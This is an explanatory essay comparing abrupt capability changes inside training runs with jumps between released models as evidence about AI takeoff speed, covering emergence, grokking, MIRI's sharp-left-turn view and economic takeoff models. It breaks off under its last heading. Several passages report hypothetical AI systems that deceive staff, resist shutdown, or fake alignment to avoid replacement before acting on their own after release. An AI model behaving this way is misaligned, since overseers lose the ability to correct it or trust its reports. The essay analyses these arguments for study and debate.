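# Sudden changes inside a training run and jumps between released models as evidence about AI takeoff

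## Two kinds of sudden change, and what takeoff speed means

AI systems gain abilities suddenly in two settings. A neural network can go from failing at something to doing it reliably within a short stretch of its training, and a company can release a model that does far more than the one it replaces. People who argue about the future of AI have used both as evidence about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, often without distinguishing between them. The first is a change within a single network, while the second is a difference between two released models. They also occur over different lengths of time, and different people can observe them.

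### A training run and the model that comes out of it

A language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. A training run is the continuous process that sets those numbers and ends with the finished model.

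The run begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network a very large amount of text. At each step, the network predicts the tokens in a small batch, the training software measures the error, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Researchers locate a moment in a run by the number of steps taken or tokens read so far. The two counts are proportional as long as the batch size stays the same.

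Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the reported loss is the average over many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.8 it is 0.22, and at 1 it is zero. Any gain in that probability lowers the loss, even if the model's top-ranked token stays the same, so the loss is more sensitive to small improvements than a test that marks answers right or wrong.

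Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to complete tasks. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. This part of a run also proceeds in steps, but it increases a reward instead of reducing a prediction error.

The developer periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints protect the run against hardware failures and let researchers test the model as it was at that point. Researchers can date a change more precisely when checkpoints are closer together. If an ability is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, it may have appeared suddenly at any point between them or developed gradually over the whole interval.

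The public uses almost none of these checkpoints, and the released product can differ even from the last one. The developer gives the model standing instructions and tools such as web search, adds filters, and decides how much computation it may use on an answer. All of these can change what a user sees without further training. Developers also make late repairs to the model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes further fine-tuning as the standard response when a developer finds an undesirable behaviour at the end of training. Testing and commercial decisions can then delay the release by weeks or months.

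In a within-run transition, an ability or internal structure goes from nearly absent to nearly complete during a small part of one training run. Many papers call this a phase change or phase transition, by analogy with freezing water. Two examples common in the literature are the formation of induction heads and grokking. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. In grokking, a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. A generation jump is the difference in capability, large or small, between a released model and its predecessor.

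### Sudden along which axis

"Sudden" describes the slope of a curve, and the slope depends on the quantity on the horizontal axis. Four different quantities appear there.

| Horizontal axis | One point on the curve | What a steep rise means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | A checkpoint of a single run | The model gained the ability in a small part of its training |
| Model size | A finished model, trained separately from the others | Models above a certain size have the ability and smaller ones lack it |
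| Release order | A product | The new model does much more than the previous one |
| Calendar time | The best AI in existence on that date | Capability rose a great deal in weeks or months |

Training steps and model size are the easiest to confuse, because researchers speak of phase transitions in both cases. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Each point on their curves is a separate model at the end of its own run, so a steep curve doesn't show what happened inside any of those runs. Suppose that models of every size acquired some ability abruptly, a tenth of the way through training. Each run would contain a sudden transition, but the curve across sizes would be flat, since every finished model would have the ability. If instead only the largest model acquired the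 ability, and did so gradually over its whole run, the curve across sizes would rise sharply even though no run contained a sudden transition.

Plotting models by release order also distorts comparisons, because it spaces them evenly whether they came out three months or two years apart, and whether the developer spent twice as much on the new model or fifty times as much. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, training method and tools all at once, so the height of the jump does not show what caused it.

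People have to react in calendar time. If each training step takes about equally long, a change confined to 2 per cent of the steps in a 100-day run takes two days. During those two days, the change reaches nobody outside the developer. Customers and competitors encounter the new ability when the developer releases the model, or when its effects leak out in some other way.

How sudden a change looks depends on the scale of the horizontal axis as much as on the quantity it shows. Graphs of training and of model size often have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. If a run of 100,000 steps is plotted this way from step 1, the last 90 per cent of the run, from step 10,000 onwards, gets one fifth of the width. A score that starts to climb at step 30,000 and reaches its maximum at step 100,000 fills about a tenth of the width and looks nearly vertical,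 although the climb lasted for 70 per cent of the run. Published curves of grokking often have such an axis, so their steepness is a poor guide to how long the change took.

Inside a training run, a linear axis comes closest to showing how long a change lasted, because time passes in proportion to steps. Across model generations, a logarithmic axis can track time better. If developers multiply the computation they spend on training by a roughly constant factor each year, equal ratios of computation correspond to equal stretches of time.

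### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

The vertical axis can mislead too. Suppose the answer to a test question is ten tokens long and the grader accepts it only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answer right |
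| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The loss improves steadily, roughly halving from each row to the next, while the share of fully correct answers rises from about one in nine to three in five. The effect is stronger at lower accuracies. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred questions, the same score as a model that has learned nothing.

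In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) use this arithmetic to challenge the emergence literature. They start from the common observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow, often as a power law. They then show that if an answer is scored as correct only when every token is correct, this smooth improvement looks like a sudden jump. They concede that tokens are not independent, but find that treating them as independent still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

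Their main test used four models of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, the models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved steadily with size. Adding test questions also made the change look less abrupt, because it showed that the small models scored above chance even under exact match. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, with nothing in between, so even a gradual rise over that range could look like a step. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, pointed out that exact match treats an answer that is off by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion digits.

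A hard threshold, like a long answer, can make smooth improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score changes smoothly with scale but the recorded result can change sharply because the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a fixed value. Multiple-choice tests behave this way. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 moves from wrong to right, while its squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had catalogued on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and found that over 92 per cent appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading.

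The objection is strong against the curves it addresses, which have model size on the horizontal axis. It does not explain abrupt changes in continuous quantities during training. For example, Barez and colleagues recount that a small bump in the training loss occurs in the same narrow window as the formation of induction heads. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts their criticism and looks for jumps in continuous measures instead. It reports several that coincide, including changes in word length and vocabulary, though only in small models.

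The arithmetic is only partly reassuring, because some tasks require every part to be right. A program with one fatal error does not run, so for someone who needs working programs, the rise from 0.11 to 0.60 is what matters, however smoothly the loss fell. A better metric makes such a change easier to predict, but the model's usefulness still changes.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, measured either in calendar time or by its effect on the economy. Under the best-known economic definition, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a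 year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

The condition is informative only if the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise, provided the economy does not shrink, any one-year doubling would meet it, because the year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles. Christiano expects the condition to hold because he expects very powerful AI to arrive, and to speed up growth, some years before incredibly powerful AI.

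His label has caused confusion. A slow takeoff in this sense can bring large effects sooner than a fast one, because weaker systems transform the economy first. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean longer timelines, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Output is also an indirect gauge of what AI can do. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates the difficulty with a toy economy in which total output is human output plus AI output, with AI a perfect substitute for people. Suppose human output stays constant and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output. Over the four years before that, total output grows by a factor of 1.98, so the economy narrowly fails Christiano's test. If AI output grows by a factor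 of 2.5 a year instead, the economy passes easily. If AI output quadruples every year, the economy fails clearly, because total output has risen by only half when the one-year doubling begins. AI improves at a steady rate in all three cases, and whether the economy passes depends on that rate.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that economic growth is overrated as a measure of takeoff speed. A report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offers an alternative, the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This definition depends on what AI could do, so slow adoption by businesses does not distort it. However, somebody has to judge what a system could readily automate, whereas statistical offices already publish output figures.

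The toy economy also shows why speed and continuity are separate properties. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines progress as discontinuous if it switches to a new mode of growth, which appears as a step in capability or in the rate at which capability rises. It counts progress as fast if the trend is steep enough, even if the trend is unbroken. An AI sector that quadruples every year is fast and continuous, and so is a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next by a little more than the one before. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), agrees that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, but adds that it could look much like one to the people living through it.

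AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Its example is computer chess, where ratings in 2007 rose in one step by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress, and no takeoff followed. A real discontinuity can matter little if the ability is narrow or if little else depends on it.

A transition within a training run is sudden when measured in training steps, but takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. Whether such a transition also causes a sudden change in calendar time depends on what AI could already do before the run began and on how valuable the new ability is. One question is therefore which change bears on takeoff speed, the transition inside a run or the jump between released models. Another is who can see each change, since the developer has the checkpoints and everyone else sees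 only the released product. A third is whether anything would warn the developer early enough to act if a dangerous ability appeared abruptly in the middle of a run.

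## The view that one training run could bring a sudden takeoff

Some AI safety researchers think that a single AI system could become dangerously capable quickly, perhaps while its developer is still training it. If they are right, experience with earlier, weaker systems would be a poor guide to that system. The best-known version of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, whose members reasoned mainly from human evolution. Other writers then tried to support the view with the abrupt changes researchers had found inside training runs.

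### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI named the expected change the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. The team need not have trained it for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

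He also expects alignment to fail at the same moment. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developer wants. He compares the failure to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes. Those ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both habits spread their genes. Their descendants became able to reason about genetic success but did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

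To explain why capability should spread further than alignment, Soares compares general competence to a well that many paths lead into. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making useful plans, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. Training therefore pulls a system towards general competence from many starting points, but not towards any particular use of that competence. "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into," he writes. A competent system also has a reason to resist whatever would stop it from reaching its aims, including being switched off, so the developer's safety training works against the system's own reasoning.

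He imagines a company that trains several systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. When one system then takes the turn, its training against wishful thinking still works in new situations, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails. It starts to deceive the staff when that is useful.

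Soares gives no figure for how long the turn would take. The image of a system sliding into a well suggests a change during training, but he does not say that all of it must happen within one run. He says he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, since humans outstripped other animals without redesigning their brains. Some people object that a state or other large organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI, which would keep the stronger one in check. He replies that natural selection also worked continuously, yet it produced a species that broke sharply with earlier trends in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists the usual answers to this, including that culture was a one-off invention, and declines to argue further there.

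Soares admits that the view is hard to test in advance. He expects systems to do well on moral questions before the turn, so he does not count such results against the view and learns very little from good behaviour in existing models. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he cannot specify those thresholds beforehand.

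Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made related claims in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His reason is that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and diverges from the developer's wishes elsewhere. He adds that developers must get alignment right on the first system able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave no one alive to try again. He also thinks fast gains in capability are likely, and that such a gain could simultaneously break many of the conditions that earlier safety work relied on.

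Yudkowsky's clearest example of speed within a single run is AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero improved enormously from its first hours, but it was a much smaller advance over the best existing Go program, since DeepMind's earlier programs had already beaten the best human players. Go also has a perfect measure of success, which most work outside games lacks.

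He too uses human evolution as his example of a gain across many fields at once. He describes a takeoff of about 50,000 years, in which farming arrived after some 40,000 years, and contraception and most advanced technology came later still. Fifty thousand years is about 2,000 generations, a short time for natural selection, which changes a species only slightly in each generation. If a generation corresponds to a training step, then by this analogy an AI would gain a great deal in few steps. However, human genes changed little during that period. People gained their new powers by learning things and passing them on, which is more like a finished AI that keeps learning than a training run in which gradient descent installs a new ability.

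Rob Bensinger, who helped with Soares's essay, states the implication for takeoff most directly. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he expects AI with general ability in science and mathematics to vastly outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)".

### An optimiser that forms during training

The MIRI essays explain why training should draw a system towards general competence, but they do not describe the change inside the network step by step. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (2022), by the pseudonymous author orthonormal, proposes a mechanism for that change. It starts from an explanation of grokking by the researchers Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum. In their account, a network memorises its training examples first because it can do so one small adjustment at a time, whereas a general rule needs several parts that work together. Once further memorising brings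 little gain, the main influence is regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions that is built into training. Regularisation favours a compact rule over thousands of stored answers, and when such a rule starts to form, training quickly replaces the stored answers with it.

The post illustrates this with a network that predicts the night sky as seen from planets in many star systems. At first the network stores the path of every planet. Later it finds a geometrical rule that reproduces the stored curves more efficiently, and then Kepler's laws, which are more efficient still. By then it can also predict the skies of a star system it has never seen.

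The same process might produce a planner. Imagine an AI that has memorised excellent behaviour for a complicated environment through reinforcement learning. A small component that notices regularities and works out good actions could replace much of what the AI has stored. AI safety researchers call such a component a mesa-optimiser: an optimiser that training creates inside a network, as distinct from the training algorithm itself. At first it may choose correctly only in a few straightforward situations. Handing those situations over to it makes the network simpler if

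*complexity of the stored behaviour in those situations > complexity of the optimiser + complexity of specifying the situations.*

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce an abrupt change. Suppose the stored behaviour for one group of situations takes 10,000 units of complexity, an optimiser takes 6,000, and a way to recognise the situations takes 1,000. Handing the whole group over to the optimiser saves 3,000 units. Suppose the stored behaviour for a second group takes 2,000 units, and recognising its situations takes 500. This group alone would not justify building an optimiser, but the network already has one, so handing over the second group saves 1,500 units. After the first handover, the optimiser can spread to situations that would not have justified it before, as long as it chooses correctly in them.

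Training selects this optimiser only for matching good behaviour in the training environment. orthonormal concludes that the optimiser's preferences about anything else are arbitrary, and that how dangerous this is depends on its relative strength. If it is only slightly better than what it replaced, or competes with other optimisers, it has little capacity for anything but the task. If it is far better, it has spare capacity, and might work out how training selects it and pretend to share the developer's aims so that it isn't replaced.

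The argument therefore depends on a capability overhang, meaning a large unused potential that a new method can exploit at once. The post cites human evolution as evidence that one is likely. Hominids went from small tribes to a global civilisation in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and the author suspects that accumulated cultural knowledge caused this more than any genetic change did. By analogy, the first optimiser in a network would use the same computing resources much more effectively than the methods around it.

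The post ends with a story in which an optimiser takes over one obscure subtask of a large model. The model as a whole does not seem generally intelligent, so the developers release it. The optimiser then detects that its inputs have changed and that training no longer selects it in the same way, and it begins to experiment.

In a comment under the post, LawrenceC objected that the grokking research does not supply a mechanism, because grokking setups differ materially from language-model training. Typical grokking experiments train a small network on the same limited set of examples many times. Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have no comparable period in which they have memorised all the data but not yet learned a general rule. LawrenceC did take a broader lesson from grokking: simple, general solutions often exist but need many components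 of the network to work together, and training tends to favour these solutions after enough data.

The objection weakens the route through complete memorisation, but orthonormal also considers an optimiser that forms earlier, as induction heads do, and regards this case as especially dangerous. Here, comparing complexities is not enough to show that training would favour the optimiser, because the network has no near-perfect behaviour for it to reproduce more simply. The optimiser would have to improve performance, and a large improvement should show in the training score. A developer might also change the setup on purpose. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative proposal by the essayist Gwern Branwen, recommends high learning rates and regularisation in very large networks to trigger grokking.

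### The argument as four premises

Together, these writings suggest an argument with four premises.

1. Abilities can form abruptly within a training run.
2. A general ability to plan or to do research could form in this way.
3. That ability would be far stronger than anything that preceded it.
4. The developer would not notice the change before it mattered.

If all four hold, very powerful AI could appear within a few days, with no slightly weaker system before it to serve as a warning. The experiments on induction heads and grokking support the claim that abilities can form abruptly, but they show this only for narrow abilities such as continuing a repeated pattern or doing modular arithmetic.

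Extending this to planning or research requires a further assumption about what those abilities consist of. If planning depends on one compact component that does nothing until all its parts are in place, it could appear abruptly. If it consists of many skills that are useful separately, such as keeping track of subgoals, estimating costs and spotting mistakes, a network could acquire them one at a time. Yudkowsky favors the first view, claiming in *AGI Ruin* that general intelligence has a relatively simple core structure. His evidence is that humans can walk on the Moon even though they evolved for other tasks.

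*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, a short forum post, divides its evidence in the same way. It cites grokking to show that progress within a single domain comes in lumps. It then uses the difference between chimpanzees and humans to show that a component of intelligence can work across domains and that takeoff has a threshold. One commenter disputed the grokking evidence, arguing that the original graph looks sudden because its axis is logarithmic. In that graph, grokking begins about 3 per cent of the way through training.

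Almost nothing seen inside training runs supports the claim about strength. The claim is also ambiguous, because the new ability could be far stronger than what the same network could do an hour earlier or than what the best AI anywhere can do. Every training run starts with a network that can do nothing useful, so a large gain over an earlier checkpoint is normal. A sudden takeoff requires a large gain over the best existing AI, and Soares, Yudkowsky and orthonormal all rely on human evolution to argue for such a gain.

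Whether the developer would notice depends partly on what it measures. Grokking barely changes a network's score on its training examples, so a developer would need to test checkpoints on new material to see it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that tests of an AI's behaviour could not settle how clever it is, because an AI with strategic awareness could deceive its operators. This is an argument about what a capable system could do, and neither the grokking experiments nor human evolution shows it happening. It also depends on the other premises. A system cannot plan to hide an ability before it can plan, so a gradual change would leave a period in which accurate test results showed the ability growing, while an abrupt change might not.

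### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) disputes the analogy behind the claim about strength. Pope agrees that human capability rose sharply, but argues that the cause has no counterpart in AI development.

Lifetime learning is far faster than natural selection, but in most species it cannot build up, because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and has to start learning again. Human culture changed this by letting people pass part of what they had learned to their children, who added to it.

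Pope estimates that cultural learning runs about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, about 120,000 updates per generation remain, which Pope rounds to 100,000. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one step of natural selection, though Pope thinks brain updates are probably better. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the jump came when culture began to preserve some of the learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

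AI developers put most of their computation into one large run and keep what it learns, so they do not waste learning on that scale. Researchers have tried methods in which an outer process tunes an inner learner, but nothing close to a billionfold imbalance between the two has proved useful. Pope's example is model-agnostic meta-learning, which used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Other researchers later matched its performance with almost none of that inner computation.

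Developers discard earlier training when they train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before. If the factor is ten, all earlier models together used about 11 per cent as much computation as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add only that much. Culture, by contrast, made humans accumulate knowledge many thousands of times faster.

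Some readers objected that other animals also learn from their parents, so culture alone cannot explain why only humans took off. Pope answered that in other species each generation gets the same fixed advantage from its parents, while human culture could pass on more and more. Other readers thought the cause might be something else, such as an evolutionary race to understand and manipulate one another. That would undermine Pope's explanation, but it would not restore the analogy, because nobody can say whether an unknown cause would also operate in a training run.

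Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), which refers to Pope's essay by another title, stresses how narrow Pope's claim is. Pope argues only that human history supports neither a fast nor a gradual takeoff. He still considers a fast takeoff possible by two routes. AI could contribute so much to AI research that progress speeds up further progress, or AI could seek out new training data that gives it useful abilities, for example by running rapid biological experiments. Both are feedback loops that extend across many training runs, and Pope expects researchers could study each in weaker systems first.

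### Byrnes's reply, and his later view

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, replied in the discussion of Pope's essay that the single-run scenario could hold without evidence from evolution. He thought it depended on whether one group's run could produce "importantly new and different capabilities" compared with the best relevant earlier run, which is the comparison that bears on takeoff. He thought a run could do this, and gave grokking, better algorithms and autonomous learning as possible causes.

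Pope had answered that he did not expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computation than its predecessors. Byrnes called this a straw man, since none of his three causes needs such a leap in computation. Pope then accepted that jumps from sources like these were more likely than a repeat of the human case, and said that his essay was mainly about evolution as evidence. This left open how large such jumps would be. Grokking does little to settle that question, because the experiments show a network abruptly mastering a small task, not a model overtaking the best of its predecessors.

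Byrnes has a stronger case when he argues from autonomous learning. Mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero improved in a similar way within its own game. Byrnes argued that if a developer made such learning work in a general system, the system might improve very quickly and in many fields at once. Another participant replied that this was one kind of large algorithmic advance, and he saw no particular reason to expect it to come in bigger leaps than others.

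Byrnes later developed the idea in full in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He says that open-ended progress requires ways to generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He argues that Pope's account of culture covers how people generate and transmit ideas but neglects selection and accumulation. An AI that did all three could go far beyond existing human knowledge. He judges that the models publicly available at the time did not do this to any significant degree, because what they worked out while in use did not change their permanent knowledge. He leaves open whether unreleased models were already starting to do so.

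Byrnes now agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. He instead imagines a designer who creates the human brain and its drives 100,000 years ago, leaves people alone, and returns today. Their brains have hardly changed, but they have invented contraception, video games and nuclear weapons, and the designer could not have foreseen most of what they now do and want. Byrnes responds to the suggestion that the human jump was a single event by saying that she would be at least as surprised after another 100,000 years. The designer represents programmers who build a learning system and leave it to work things out with little supervision.

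On this account, the sharp left turn is the arrival of AI that can keep learning without limit. Byrnes says it might look like one new run, with a better learning method, in which ability keeps rising. But he would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run", lasting perhaps a couple of years. He remains pessimistic because he expects people to waste that time. A two-year transition would give developers time to release several models that outsiders could test. If people still failed to prepare, the cause would be something other than a lack of warning from inside one run.

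## The view that takeoff speed shows in the sequence of models

People who expect a gradual takeoff judge its speed by the successive models that companies build and use. They think an abrupt change inside one training run matters little, because people will already be using systems nearly as capable as the resulting model. Paul Christiano made this case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which also proposed the four-year doubling test. Later writers, several of them economists, also study successive models, but they think takeoff could be fast because each model speeds up the research that produces the next.

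### Christiano's argument from weaker systems

Christiano argues that many groups will compete to build very powerful AI, and that a somewhat worse version of almost anything is easier to build. The worse version may be slower, more expensive or less reliable, but if it is still useful, some group will build it first. He adds that an AI slightly weaker than a very powerful one would have almost as large an effect on the world. Very powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He thinks the history of technology fits this pattern well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

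He answers several arguments for a fast takeoff the same way. If AI can improve itself, a weaker AI will already have been improving itself more slowly. If enlarging a trained model suddenly makes it much better, somebody will have trained a lesser model first.

He takes the comparison between humans and chimpanzees more seriously. If the last AI before the powerful one were no more useful for science than a chimpanzee, takeoff would probably be fast. But chimpanzees were never selected for scientific ability, while developers will train every AI to be useful. Like Pope's argument from culture, this implies that AI need not repeat the human jump.

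*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate between the two men, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In that debate, Yudkowsky argued that a small technical difference can make a large practical difference. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, he said, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. The company's first protein-structure program, AlphaFold, was not good enough to replace other methods, but AlphaFold 2 was. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to stop weaker AI from transforming the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner.

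Both of his software examples come from narrow fields, where a tool can be useless until it passes a single threshold. An AI that does many kinds of work would pass such thresholds at different times, so its total effect should grow more smoothly. That reasoning fails if one core ability underlies most of the others, as Yudkowsky believes. The two men therefore disagree mainly about what general intelligence consists of, which examples from Go and biology can't settle.

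### When a transition inside a run would matter

If Christiano is right, a sudden change inside a training run matters for takeoff only if the finished model is far ahead of every system already in use. Suppose the best AI in use can do 40 per cent of the tasks in a job, and a competitor's new model goes from 5 per cent to 42 per cent during one day of training. The new model has gained 37 percentage points, but the best available AI improves by only two.

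Now suppose that the same day of training takes the new model from 5 per cent to 90 per cent, 50 points above anything in use. Customers and rivals would face the same gap on release day if the climb had taken two months. The abruptness affects how much time the developer has to notice the change, while the effect on everyone else depends on the size of the gap.

Competition makes such a gap less likely, since rivals with similar chips and methods will usually be close behind. It helps less if one company finds a better method and keeps it secret, which is close to the case Byrnes had in mind.

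### Davidson's model of a fast but continuous takeoff

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, but argues that it could still be very fast. He uses the Open Philanthropy measure, which runs from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the distance between these two levels of capability by the speed at which AI crosses it.

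The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the stronger AI than the weaker one, where

*effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.*

Doubling software efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling the computation. Davidson's best guess is that the stronger AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He bases this partly on GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2. He guesses that two improvements of that size might be enough, which would mean a factor of 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100. He describes all this evidence as weak.

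If AI gave no help with research, growing investment would multiply effective compute by about three each year on average, and a simple calculation gives a takeoff of eight years. But AI would take over part of the research well before it could do all of it. If it took over half of the tasks, people could spend all their time on the other half, and about twice as much would get done. The company could also run many copies of the AI, so the automated half could expand further and partly make up for the shortage of human work. In Davidson's formula, automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*), and by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³ however many copies the company runs. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The exponent of 3 reflects his guess about how much the remaining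 human tasks limit total output.

His full simulation includes further delays. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 years with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median takeoff lasted about 3 years. It lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Once AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as professionals, he expects it to far surpass them within a year.

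In these simulations, capability rises smoothly with research effort, so no takeoff depends on a sudden transition inside a run. Takeoffs of under a year mostly occur when the distance is short and developers cross it by devoting a much larger share of the world's chips to the largest run. Davidson considers real jumps separately, and gives about a 6 per cent chance to a jump near the human range worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

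### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A better AI can do more research, but discoveries become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare these two effects using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

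They illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months. If the one after that takes 18, it lasts four and a half months, even with four researchers, so progress is slowing down. If instead the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even an endless series would fit into eight months. Physical limits would slow real progress at some point before that.

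A loop that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold within a year, even though each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. For image-recognition software, Eth and Davidson cite a median estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Davidson's 2023 figure for AI software was 1.25, based on what he called a shaky estimate of research spending. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence, and consider both the data and the models behind existing estimates flawed. The image-recognition figure, for example, measures research effort by the number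 of researchers in the field, and it concerns the compute needed to train software, while the toy model concerns the compute needed to run it.

The condition that *r* exceeds 1 applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general one, which also covers the period when people still do part of it:

*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1.*

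Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. The return to research corresponds to *r*. If AI does all the research and its output grows in proportion to software efficiency, the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition is that *r* exceeds 1. When the condition holds, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue without more human researchers or more computation for training.

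### An example: research speed rises from 1.2 to 2

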